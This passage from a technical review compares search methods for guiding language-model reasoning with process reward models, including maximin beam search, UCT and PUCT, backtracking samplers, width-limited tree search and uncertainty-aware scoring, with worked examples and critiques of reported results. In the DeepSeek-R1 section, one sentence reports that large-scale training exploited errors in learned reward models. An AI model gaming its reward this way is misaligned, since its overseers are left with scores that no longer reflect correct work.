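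Joo and Klabjan measure similarity using the PRM's last hidden state, its internal representation of the prefix, as an embedding. If *c* is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, their squared distance is *d*² = 2 − 2*c*, and the similarity of the prefixes is given by a radial basis function kernel, exp(−γ*d*²). It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The search sets γ so that a pair with the median squared distance has a similarity of about 0.61. Similarity is therefore relative to the current candidates. If they are all rewordings of one idea, the rule still treats the more distant rewordings as different.

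Suppose the search must keep two of three prefixes. A scores 0.80, its rewording A′ scores 0.78, and C, which uses another method, scores 0.60. The similarity is 0.95 between A and A′ and 0.10 between C and each of the others. With *B* = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Prefixes kept | Total score | Sum of similarities | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 1.58 | 3.90 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
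| A and C | 1.40 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| A′ and C | 1.38 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Beam search would keep A and A′, but maximin search keeps A and C. C's smaller penalty makes up for a score up to 0.25 lower than that of A′. If C scored 0.40, maximin search would drop it.

### Why the penalty equals the worst-case error

The penalty comes from an assumption that the PRM makes similar errors on similar prefixes. The derivation has five steps:

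1. The kernel makes it possible to represent each prefix as a vector of length 1, such that the dot product of two vectors equals the similarity of the two prefixes.
2. Assume that the PRM's error on a prefix is the dot product of the prefix's vector with an unknown error vector, whose length is at most *B*. No single error can then exceed *B*, and nearly identical prefixes have nearly identical errors.
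3. The total error on the kept prefixes is the dot product of the error vector with the sum of their vectors.
4. A dot product is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the worst total error is *B* times the length of that sum.
5. The squared length of the sum is the sum of all the pairwise similarities, which gives the penalty in the formula.

The combined error of two identical prefixes can reach 2*B*, because whatever inflates one score inflates the other. For two prefixes with zero similarity, the combined error can reach about 1.41*B*. Subtracting the largest possible combined error from the total score gives the lowest true total that the assumption allows. The search maximizes this minimum, hence the name "maximin".

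The guarantee depends on *B* being large enough. If the true scores for a calibration set were known, one could calculate the smallest *B* that fits the observed errors. Joo and Klabjan had no such scores in their experiments, so they estimated *B* from how much the PRM's step scores varied within each solution. They describe this as a heuristic, and it could miss a PRM that is consistently and confidently wrong.

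They also prove that, under certain conditions, a beam containing only similar non-viable prefixes is not the best set under their formula. One condition is that the best viable prefix scores only slightly below the weakest prefix in the beam. Swapping the two would then improve the beam under the formula, but a different set, perhaps with no viable prefixes, could still be better.

The rare step in the example with 0.8 + 3.1 scores far below its rivals. If the search keeps four of 16 prefixes, the common ones are exact copies, and the rare one has zero similarity to them, the rare step survives only if *B* is above about 0.48. On 100 MATH problems, fixed *B* values of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave accuracies of 71%, 78%, 77% and 74%. At the two best values, the search would have dropped the rare step. The differences amount to only a few problems, but they suggest that maximin search works best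 when it keeps dissimilar steps that score only slightly too low to be selected otherwise.

### How the search finds the set

Checking every possible set is impractical, since there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 prefixes from 64. Joo and Klabjan find a good set by approximation:

1. *Simplify the penalty.* The square root of *z* is the minimum of *z*/(2η) + η/2 over all positive η. Once η is fixed, the penalty is a simple sum over pairs. The search tries a range of values of η from √*m* to *m*, where *m* is the number of prefixes to keep, each 5% larger than the last.
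2. *Build a set.* For each η, the search adds one prefix at a time. It calculates how much each remaining prefix would improve the result, and picks at random among the *m* best. It also tries a purely greedy start and a random one.
3. *Swap.* The search exchanges a kept prefix for a dropped one whenever this improves the result, for up to 30 passes.
4. *Choose.* It compares the resulting sets using the original formula and keeps the best.

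The random picks in the second operation support a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the approximation. The whole procedure added 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates. Accuracy on the 100 problems fell from 79% to 77% without the swaps, and to 74% with straight-line distances between unnormalised embeddings.

### Results of maximin search

Joo and Klabjan tested two small generators with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Each cell shows the accuracy of PRM-guided beam search first and maximin search second.

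| Generator and candidates | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 87.4% → 88.9% | 72.4% → 76.8% | 8.9% → 16.7% | 13.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 87.5% → 89.3% | 76.6% → 78.8% | 15.6% → 16.7% | 17.8% → 17.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 88.9% → 89.8% | 63.2% → 63.8% | 4.4% → 8.9% | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 91.4% → 91.2% | 66.4% → 70.2% | 7.8% → 8.9% | 6.7% → 7.8% |

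The MATH results are the most informative because that test has 500 problems and maximin search improved on beam search in all four settings. It also beat best-of-N there by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Across all 16 comparisons with the other methods, it was best in ten and tied for best in four.

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 17–35% over PRM-guided beam search. These are relative gains, and they depend heavily on AIME, where each test has only 30 problems. With Phi-3.5-mini and 16 candidates, accuracy on AIME 2024 doubles from 4.4% to 8.9%, but this is little more than one extra problem solved. The relative gains in the table's four rows average about 28%, 3%, 26% and 9%, which does not match the reported 17–35%. The average gains are 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. For Phi-3.5-mini on AIME 2024 with 64 candidates, the text reports a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, but the table lists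 7.8% and 8.9%.

In the earlier noise test on 100 MATH problems, maximin search lost much less accuracy than beam search. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 reduced accuracy by a relative 1.4% for maximin search and 12.7% for beam search. With a standard deviation of 3.0, the reductions were 5.4% and 16.9%. However, this noise was independent for each score, while the penalty is designed for errors that similar prefixes share. One likely reason the penalty still helped is that noisier step scores raise the estimate of *B*, which makes the search rely less on the scores.

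Joo and Klabjan also varied the generator's temperature. Maximin search beat ordinary beam search without a PRM by 8.0 points at a temperature of 0.3, 4.6 at 0.7 and 4.0 at 1.0. The smaller gains at higher temperatures fit the idea that the penalty helps most when the generator repeats itself, but the comparison doesn't separate the penalty's benefit from the PRM's.

### Rare correct routes or shared errors

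Keeping different prefixes can help even if rare routes are no more likely to be correct than common ones. If a prefix has a 60% chance of being viable, keeping an exact copy of it leaves the chance of having at least one viable prefix at 60%, while keeping an unrelated prefix with only a 40% chance raises it to 76% (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). The second prefix protects against an error in the first, which is the reasoning behind maximin search.

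Most of the evidence fits hedging at least as well as it fits the rescue of rare correct routes. DVTS gained most on easy and medium problems, where common methods should usually work. Joo and Klabjan also tested a version of best-of-N with a bonus for solutions that resemble the others. It beat plain best-of-N in six of 16 comparisons, tied in six and lost in four, so favouring typical solutions did no clear harm. However, maximin search had the highest accuracy of all the methods on the hardest MATH problems, where a correct route is more likely to be rare. Joo and Klabjan did not record how often the generator proposes the steps in each newly solved problem, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

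To improve accuracy, a search that keeps varied candidates also needs a reliable way to choose the final answer. Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, studied language models that start with a fully masked solution and gradually fill it in, so the PRM scores partly masked drafts. With eight candidates per GSM8K problem, independent sampling produced an average of 4.31 distinct answers and 81.1% coverage. Keeping only the highest-scoring draft at each selection step reduced these to 1.75 and 67.3%. A particle method raised them to 3.95 and 77.9%, but when the same PRM picked the final answer, accuracy was 65.5%, almost the same as the 65.2% from keeping only the top draft. A PRM retrained on finished solutions reached 75.4% accuracy when choosing among the independent samples, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it on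 the particle method's candidates.

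## UCB-style selection and returning to abandoned branches

Beam search cannot return to a prefix it has dropped, even if it keeps dissimilar prefixes. MCTS can, because it keeps the whole tree, but it needs a rule for when to revisit a branch with a poor score. The usual rules come from research on multi-armed bandits and add a bonus to branches with few visits. A branch's bonus grows while the search visits other branches.

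### UCB1

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The simplest version, UCB1, pulls the lever with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln *n* / *m*),

where *n* is the total number of pulls so far, *m* is the number of pulls of that lever, and payouts lie between 0 and 1. The average favours levers that have paid well. The bonus shrinks as the player pulls that lever and grows slowly while the player pulls others, so no lever stays out of play forever.

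The form of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent payouts. The chance that a lever's average falls short of its true rate by more than the bonus is at most 1/*n*⁴, so the average plus the bonus is almost always at least the true rate. A worse lever can be chosen only while its bonus is large, and each pull shrinks that bonus, so its expected number of pulls grows only in proportion to ln *n*.

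In the earlier two-lever example, the greedy player got stuck on the worse lever, but UCB1 soon returns to the better one. Even if the better lever pays nothing on its first trial and the worse one pays every time, after six pulls the worse lever's UCB1 score is 1.85 and the better lever's is 1.89, so the player tries the better lever again on the seventh pull.

### UCT

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári extended this idea to trees, in a rule called UCT. It treats each node as a slot machine whose levers are the node's children. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, write the total for a child *s* with parent *p* as

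*V*(*s*) + *w*√(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*)).

*V*(*s*) is the average result of all visits that passed through the child, *N* is the number of visits, and *w* sets the weight given to exploration. With *w* = √2, the formula is UCB1. MCTS applies it at every node on the way down the tree. A child's average result, unlike a lever's, can improve over time because the search below it increasingly favors continuations that work.

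When the search adds a prefix, it can use the PRM's score as the result of the visit, without a rollout. Each backed-up average is then a mean of PRM scores from further down the tree. At the end, the search can also use PRM scores to choose among the finished solutions.

Averaging initially undervalues a step with only one good continuation. If nine continuations score 0.3 and one scores 1, the step's average is 0.37. The search then favours the good continuation, and after ten more visits that also score 1, the average rises to about 0.69. A rare route with only one good continuation can recover this way, but only if the exploration bonus brings the search back often enough to find that continuation.

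### PUCT

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a variant called PUCT. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, give its total for a move as

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the move's average result, *n* is the number of visits to that move, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves at that node, and *c* is a constant. *P* is the probability a neural network assigns to the move before any search. In a reasoning search, *P* is the probability the generator assigns to the step.

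The factor *P* lets a chess program ignore most legal moves in a position, since a well-trained network already rates them as hopeless. UCT lacks this factor, and its bonus is infinite for an unvisited child, so it tries every child of a node once before visiting any twice.

### The rare step after eleven visits

In the question about 0.8 + 3.1, suppose the search has visited the common step ten times and the rare step once, and each visit to a step returned the same PRM score as before. Both constants are 1.

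| | Common step | Rare step |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's probability | 95% | 5% |
| Average PRM score | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Visits | 10 | 1 |
| UCT bonus | √(ln 11 / 10) = 0.49 | √(ln 11 / 1) = 1.55 |
| UCT total | 1.29 | 1.95 |
| PUCT bonus | 0.95 × √11 / 11 = 0.29 | 0.05 × √11 / 2 = 0.08 |
| PUCT total | 1.09 | 0.48 |

UCT selects the rare step. If the averages do not change, it visits that step three times in a row before returning to the common one. The rare step would then get roughly 12 of the first 100 visits and 30 of the first 1,000.

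PUCT stays with the common step because it multiplies the rare step's bonus by the generator's 5% probability for that step. With fixed averages, it would not return to the rare step until the two had about 328 visits in total. Czech and colleagues count an unvisited move as a loss. If a reasoning search likewise gave unvisited steps a value of 0, PUCT would visit the common step 293 times before first trying the rare one. Czech and colleagues start with a larger constant, 2.5 for chess results between −1 and 1, which is equivalent to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that constant, the search would return to the rare step somewhat sooner, after about 234 total visits instead of 328.

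In a reasoning search, PUCT counts the generator's preference twice. The generator seldom proposes the rare step, and when it does, the selection rule gives the step a smaller exploration bonus because its probability is low. If the search gave the two distinct steps equal values of *P*, the totals would be 0.95 for the common step and 1.23 for the rare one, and PUCT would choose the rare one. However, the search would also make more visits to other improbable steps, most of which are mistakes.

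### A second visit to a wrong score

The theory behind UCB1 assumes that each pull of a lever is a fresh, independent sample of its true payout. The average then approaches the truth, and the bonus measures how far off it may still be. A frozen PRM, however, gives a prefix the same score on every visit, so more visits reduce the sampling error in the average but not the PRM's bias. UCT could give the rare step 30 visits in 1,000 and learn nothing from them if the PRM also underrates every continuation. (A bonus based on the PRM's own uncertainty tries to direct visits to the prefixes it may have misjudged.)

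The visits become useful when they produce new evidence, such as a finished solution whose answer a program can check. Suppose the one visit to the rare step had ended in a verified answer, so that its average was 1 instead of 0.4. Its PUCT total would be 1.083, compared with 1.086 for the common step. The search would visit the common step once more and then switch. If the program had also checked the common step's answers and found them wrong, that step's average would be 0 and the search would switch immediately.

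Without a checker, the best hope is that the PRM scores the rare route more accurately once it is complete. Cinquin and colleagues tested a version of MCTS that relied on the scores of finished solutions, but on average it was no more accurate than best-of-8.

### Steps that the generator has not proposed

With an exploration bonus, the search can still select only steps that are already in the tree. If the search samples four first steps and never adds more, the rare step has a 19% chance of being among them, however long the search runs.

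Progressive widening lets the number of children grow with the number of visits. A common rule allows *k* × *N*^α children after *N* visits, for constants *k* and α < 1. With *k* = 1 and α = 0.5, a node can have 10 children after 100 visits and 20 after 400. If each sample has a 5% chance of producing the rare step, the chance that at least one child is that step rises from 40% with 10 children to 64% with 20. Many of the other children will be copies of the common step, so much of the sampling is redundant.

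Adaptive branching uses the scores to decide whether to widen or deepen the tree. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called AB-MCTS, which gives every node the extra option of generating a new child. The search maintains a probability distribution over the score each option would produce. It draws one number from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw, which is called Thompson sampling. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen even if its average is low.

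In the running example, most first steps sampled so far have scored 0.8, so adaptive branching favors sampling another, and the rare step may eventually appear. It will then score 0.4 and rank below most of the others. Adaptive branching makes the generator more likely to propose the step, but whether the search continues from it still depends on the scores. Misaki and colleagues designed the method for tasks with external feedback, such as the results of running a program, which could correct a misleading initial score.

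### Changing or removing the exploration term

Few experiments isolate the effect of the exploration bonus. In the most direct one, Xu and colleagues varied the bonus in width-limited tree search, a relative of MCTS that caps the number of prefixes at each depth. Qwen3-14B generated the prefixes, and the same model in "thinking" mode scored them.

| Exploration constant | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens per problem |
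|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% | 35.3% | 33,100 |
| 0.5 | 44.7% | 34.0% | 35,700 |
| 0.9 | 45.0% | 35.7% | 31,900 |

The UCB bonus was large enough to matter. Scores run from −1 to 1, and after 100 expansions with a constant of 0.5, a prefix with one visit gets a bonus of 0.76 and a prefix with ten visits gets 0.32. Yet the bonus hardly changed accuracy, and Xu and colleagues used a constant of 0 in their main experiments. The method has other ways to force variety, so the bonus may have been redundant.

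Zhou and colleagues found a larger difference when they removed more of the search method. Their system, LATS, used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, to answer 100 questions that require information from at least two Wikipedia passages. It answered 63% correctly with MCTS and 42% with depth-first search, which has no UCT selection or backed-up averages. But the depth-first version also pruned branches with low values, so the exploration bonus may account for only part of the gap. The environment also told the system whether each finished answer was correct. A search with a frozen PRM lacks this new evidence, and having it makes the 63% closer to coverage than to the accuracy of an answer chosen by a PRM. Removing the language model's own scores from LATS caused an even larger drop, from 63% to 37%.

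A search can also explore too much. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an MCTS run on one mathematics problem backtracked excessively, even from states with the highest possible value of 1.0. The paper suggests that the exploration bonus caused this but did not test it. The explanation is plausible. With UCT and an exploration weight of 1, a state that averages 1.0 after ten visits scores 1.49, while a sibling that averages 0.5 after one visit scores 2.05, so the search would select the sibling. The run estimated values with rollouts and used up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100 for a single tree.

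### Dynamic parallel tree search

Frequent switching between branches also slows a search. In *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 36.7 switches per problem when they ran tree search on 500 MATH problems. Their alternative, DPTS, extends many prefixes in parallel and divides them into exploitation and exploration nodes. Exploitation nodes pass their status to their children, so the search keeps following the same path. The search reselects exploration nodes in each cycle, taking the prefixes with the highest confidence outside the exploitation group.

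Prefixes can change groups. *Early Stop* removes an exploitation path when the confidence of its best child falls below a threshold, normally a fraction λ of the average confidence so far. *Deep Seek* promotes an exploration node whose confidence exceeds a similar threshold. After five solutions are complete, the Early Stop threshold rises to the highest confidence seen so far, which stops nearly all other paths.

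With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator, DPTS scored 59.2% on the MATH problems in 45 seconds per problem, while MCTS scored 56.6% in 117 seconds. Most of DPTS's benefit is speed, since running MCTS in parallel already raised its accuracy to 58.8%. Early Stop without the exploration group scored 57.0% in 32 seconds, so exploration recovered about two percentage points but added 13 seconds per problem.

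This kind of exploration does little for a step in which the model has low confidence, because the search always takes the most confident of the remaining prefixes. Ding and colleagues defend this choice by reporting that low-confidence nodes were the earliest route to the best solution only 6.2% of the time. However, "best" here means the highest reward score, so the figure doesn't measure how often such nodes lead to correct solutions that the PRM underrates. Their threshold test suggests that some of these nodes are worth keeping, since raising λ from 0.9 to 1.0 for both thresholds increased the rate of early stops from 15.6% to 41.4% and lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 53.0%.

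### DeepSeek-R1's failed attempt

DeepSeek-AI reported an unsuccessful attempt at MCTS in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Its researchers prompted a model to tag its reasoning steps, searched over those steps using a pre-trained value model as a guide, and trained both models on the solutions found. They planned to repeat this cycle so that better models would produce better searches, as in AlphaGo.

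They gave two reasons for the failure. First, there are far more possible continuations than in chess, so they limited how many times the search could extend each node, which could trap it in a local optimum. Second, the value model guides every step, and it is hard to train one that judges fine-grained steps well, so the cycle did not keep producing improvements. The search in the running example fails because of the same two problems, a good step that never enters the tree and a good step that the scorer underrates.

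The failure occurred in training, and DeepSeek-AI still accepted that MCTS can improve answers when paired with a pre-trained value model. For reasoning tasks, the method it settled on used no learned reward models, because large-scale training tended to exploit their errors. It instead rewarded final answers that passed a rule-based check, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

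### A sampler that can step backwards

Rohatgi and colleagues, whose example showed small scoring errors building up over 100 letters, propose a sampler that can undo its choices. Called VGB, it aims to produce each finished solution with a probability proportional to the generator's own probability times the solution's reward. It does this by walking at random through the tree of prefixes, one move at a time:

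1. With probability one half, it stays where it is. (This is a technical device that makes the mathematics work.)
2. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring prefix. Going back one step has a weight equal to the current prefix's estimated value. Going forward to a particular next step has a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the estimated value of the longer prefix.

If the estimates are exact, the forward weights add up to the backward weight, so the walk goes back as often as it goes forward. If the estimates after the next step average less than the current estimate, it goes back more often. Suppose the common prefix has an estimate of 0.8, but the estimates after its next step average 0.1. When the walk moves from that prefix, it goes back eight times out of nine.

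Backtracking helps when a mistake lowers the score only at a later step. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a value estimate that lags one step behind the true value. It assigns the same value to every possible next step, so it can't guide a sampler that only moves forward. VGB can still use the estimate, because the value drops one step after a bad choice, which makes the walk more likely to step back.

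The main guarantee assumes that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the sampler can check the true reward of a finished solution. For solutions of *H* steps, a walk of roughly *H*²(1 + ε)⁴ moves then brings the distribution of finished solutions as close to the target as desired. Errors in the estimates therefore lengthen the walk but do not distort the result. If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, the bound is 16 times as high as with exact estimates. The walk may also stop at an unfinished prefix and have to restart, which raises the total to roughly *H*³ moves, although a modified version needs only *H*².

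Without a check on the final reward, no method can remove the error completely. A second theorem, which requires accurate estimates only on average over the target solutions, limits how rare a good solution can become. For ten steps, average errors of about 10%, and solutions that make up 90% of the target probability, the limit is a factor of about 5,800. This is a weak guarantee in practice, but the factor grows linearly with solution length, whereas it can grow exponentially with a forward-only sampler.

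The running example does not satisfy the assumptions, because the common step has a true value of 0 and an estimate of 0.8, and no finite factor can bound that error. At the root, VGB would give the rare step a weight of 0.05 × 0.4 and the common step a weight of 0.95 × 0.8, so it would take the rare step only 2.6% of the time. With a check on final answers, it would return from the common route and try again, but it would need to leave the root about 39 times on average to take the rare step. Sampling solutions independently would take about 20 attempts.

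### What backtracking adds to sampling

In Rohatgi and colleagues' example, beam search can fail even with exact values, and the beam width needed to prevent this grows rapidly with solution length. Doubling the number of choices from 20 to 40 raises the number of prefixes the beam must exceed from 512 to 524,288, while sampling in proportion to probability times value still succeeds a third of the time. But because the values are exact, a sampler that only moves forward would do as well as VGB. The example therefore supports random selection over beam search but doesn't show whether stepping back helps.

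Another of their examples applies to PRMs trained on a generator's own solutions. The generator makes 40 random choices between 0 and 1, and every acceptable sequence starts with 20 zeros, which the generator produces about once in a million attempts. Estimates can be useless for everything after those zeros and still have an average error below one in a million on the generator's output. If one ending carries half of the target probability and the sampler cannot check final rewards, no algorithm can reliably find that ending from the estimates. A PRM can therefore look almost perfect on typical solutions and give no guidance on a rare correct one.

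The experiments with VGB are small. In one, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model to write balanced brackets, 80% of them square, and then gave it a prefix containing only round brackets, which were less familiar to it. No setting of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of VGB's test cases followed the target distribution more closely than those of a forward-only sampler, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, and the test cases were about as varied. None of the experiments used a PRM on mathematical reasoning.

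### Width-limited tree search

Xu and colleagues start from a practical problem with MCTS, which can spend most of its budget near the root. On large logic puzzles, the deepest prefix that their MCTS baseline scored was only 4.7 steps down on average, and the generator had to write the rest of the solution without guidance. Their width-limited search averaged 10.4 steps. It keeps at most *W* prefixes at each depth and works as follows:

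1. The search finds the deepest layer that already holds *W* prefixes. It may extend only prefixes in that layer or below it.
2. Among these, it picks the prefix with the highest average score, and the generator writes one next step.
3. The verifier scores the new prefix, and the search updates the averages of all its ancestors.
4. When a solution is complete, the search deletes every remaining prefix that shares its first step, which makes room for other beginnings.
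5. The search stops when it has 16 solutions, or earlier if two of them give the same answer.

Without the deletions, the search can create at most *W* prefixes per layer plus the finished solutions. With *W* = 8 and solutions of up to 16 steps, that is at most 144 nodes. A full tree with eight branches at every node would have about 280 trillion prefixes at the last step alone. The cap also limits how far back the search can go. Once eight prefixes exist at the third step, the search cannot sample another first, second or third step until a deletion frees room.

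The table gives average accuracy and tokens generated per problem on four benchmarks. The Llama generator used a Skywork PRM on mathematics and coding problems. The Qwen generator used its own thinking mode as the verifier on harder problems that also included logic puzzles.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B with PRM | Qwen3-14B with itself as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 54.3%, 15,100 tokens | 38.8%, 36,400 tokens |
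| Beam search | 56.9%, 10,400 | 40.7%, 47,900 |
| MCTS | 56.1%, 65,100 | 41.2%, 115,400 |
| AB-MCTS | 55.0%, 35,100 | 40.5%, 54,100 |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4%, 21,300 | 45.7%, 29,700 |

MCTS and AB-MCTS did no better than beam search with the PRM, although they generated several times as much text. The test was unfavourable to AB-MCTS because it had to choose single steps using verifier scores, without the external feedback it was designed to use.

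Width-limited search leads clearly in both columns, but more than half of its advantage over beam search with the PRM comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems on which it scored 65.0% and beam search 52.5%. Its average lead on the other three benchmarks is 3.1 points. The token counts in the Qwen column also leave out the verifier's thinking, which may be long. Width-limited search is slower too, taking 8.3 seconds per problem with the Llama generator, compared with 2.7 for beam search.

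The deletions seem to account for most of the improvement, although Xu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the width cap and backtracking. On the Qwen benchmarks, width-limited search without deletion or early stopping scored 41.7% using about 20,900 tokens, and a narrower beam search using about as many tokens scored 41.3%. Adding deletion raised the width-limited search to 44.9% but roughly doubled the tokens. Early stopping then raised it to 45.7% and cut the tokens by almost a third. Beam search did not improve with a similar increase in tokens, so the deletions seem to have helped by forcing the search to try new beginnings.

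As evidence of recovery, Xu and colleagues report that 59 of 60 solved AIME 2024 instances involved at least one return to an earlier prefix. This is weak evidence, since a search that constantly moves between branches will usually return to one at some point, even when returning is unnecessary. Ten of those solutions came after the search had already completed a solution with a wrong answer, which is stronger evidence. However, best-of-N can also find a correct solution after a wrong one, so these cases do not show that the search succeeded by returning to a branch it had previously passed over.

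Deletion works on exact prefixes, so a reworded copy of a deleted first step counts as a new step. In the question about 0.8 + 3.1, the search would therefore keep sampling the common step after each deletion. If it did sample the rare step, the root's average would usually be higher than that step's score of 0.4, so the search would sample another first step instead of extending the rare one. Early stopping adds another risk, because two finished solutions that take the common route agree on the wrong answer and end the search.

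The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of search method. When Xu and colleagues replaced the PRM with the Llama generator's own judgements, width-limited search fell from 62.4% to 45.1% and beam search from 56.9% to 42.5%. Being able to return to abandoned branches added less than three points over beam search with the weaker verifier, whereas using the PRM improved either method by more than 14 points.

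## Using the reward model's uncertainty to direct the search

A visit-count bonus favours rarely visited branches, whether or not the PRM can score them reliably. Several newer methods instead estimate how reliable each score is. A score of 0.4 is good evidence that a step is weak if the training data contains thousands of similar steps. Without any similar steps in the data, the score is little better than a guess and should count for less in deciding what to prune.

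### Lack of data and chance

A PRM score of 0.4 can leave the outcome uncertain for two reasons. The generator may succeed from that prefix four times in ten, in which case each attempt depends on chance and more training data would not change the score. Or the PRM may have been trained on so little relevant data that a slightly different training run would have produced a very different score. Only this second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, gives the search a reason to doubt the score.

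Song, Ma and colleagues use the law of total variance to separate epistemic uncertainty from chance. Suppose five PRMs, trained from different random starts, score one prefix at 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and another at 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.85. Both sets average 0.4, and an outcome with a 40% chance of success has a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The epistemic part is the variance between the five scores. It is 0.0002 for the first prefix, so almost all the uncertainty is chance, and 0.103 for the second, or 43% of the total.

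### Ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of scorers whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. Training several full PRMs takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually attach several small output layers, called heads, to one shared language model. Heads trained on the same data tend to become alike. To prevent this, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* pairs each head with its own fixed random network. Training should make each head compensate for its random network on familiar prefixes but not on unfamiliar ones, so the heads disagree there. Song, Ma and colleagues detected unfamiliar steps with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets its set of scores from a single PRM.

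Another approach predicts a range for the value. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes PRMs to output the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of a prefix's success rate. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the loss is lowest when the measured rate falls below the prediction a tenth of the time.

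This range partly reflects sampling noise, because each measured rate came from only eight rollouts. If a prefix has a value of 0.3, eight rollouts contain no successes 6% of the time and at most one success 26% of the time. Even a PRM that had learned the value perfectly would therefore put the 10% quantile at 0.125, or one success in eight.

### Adding the uncertainty or subtracting it

An optimistic search adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the score to explore unfamiliar steps, while a pessimistic search subtracts it to avoid them. The table applies both rules to two choices between steps, adding or subtracting two standard deviations. The first choice comes from the question about 0.8 + 3.1, with invented standard deviations. The second involves the calculation error that Song, Ma and colleagues found in a real beam search.

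| Choice | Step | Score | Standard deviation | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 + 3.1 | Common, wrong | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| | Rare, correct | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Real search | Familiar, correct | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| | Unfamiliar, wrong | 0.85 | 0.18 | 1.21 | 0.49 |

In the first choice, optimism ranks the rare correct step first, but only with a large bonus. If the bonus were one standard deviation instead of two, the common step would still score higher, 0.85 to 0.70. In the second choice, optimism widens the wrong step's lead, whereas pessimism ranks the correct step first. Optimism can also cause such an error. If the wrong step had scored only 0.60, an ordinary search would have dropped it, but the bonus would have raised its score to 0.96, above the correct step's.

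With a frozen PRM, exploring an unfamiliar step may also reveal little, because the steps after it may be just as unfamiliar. A large sample contains many unfamiliar steps, most of them mistakes, and the optimistic rule picks the step with the highest combination of score and uncertainty.

### Pessimism in practice

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied pessimism to best-of-N, using an outcome model to score complete answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on atypical answers, and they subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward.

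On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per problem. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. The penalty also helped on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K answers. Final accuracy there was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with both, and 22.1% with the penalty alone.

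The 1.7% figure is far below what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions, so many of the selected answers probably failed because of their format. In the example Yu, Wu and Block examined, the penalised answer was wrong and ignored the required format. The method evidently removes odd answers that the reward model overrates, but it would also remove a correct answer reached in an unusual way.

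BayesianPRM, the ensemble with random networks, subtracts more from the score when its heads disagree. It first weights each head by its estimated reliability for the prefix, then multiplies each weight by exp(−*r*/β), where *r* is the head's score and β sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose three equally reliable heads give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With β = 0.5, the final score is 0.49 instead of the average of 0.60. If all three heads gave 0.6, the final score would be 0.60.

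On four benchmarks of questions about images, BayesianPRM averaged 56.5% in best-of-16 selection, compared with 55.0% for a standard PRM. Leaving out the pessimistic step lowered results by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each benchmark. The experiments did not include tree search, where a pessimistic score could prune an unusual prefix before later steps could show that it was right.

### The uncertainty-aware value model

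Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, use uncertainty without always adding or subtracting it. Their earlier study had traced most failed searches to the pruning of viable prefixes. The new model draws a prefix's value at random from a learned distribution:

value = *x*·*b* + *x*(*W* + *W*₀)ζ.

Here *x* is the language model's internal representation of the prefix, and *x*·*b* is the ordinary value estimate. *W*₀ is a fixed random matrix, *W* is a trained one, and ζ is a list of ten random numbers. Drawing another value requires only a new ζ, so it adds almost no computation.

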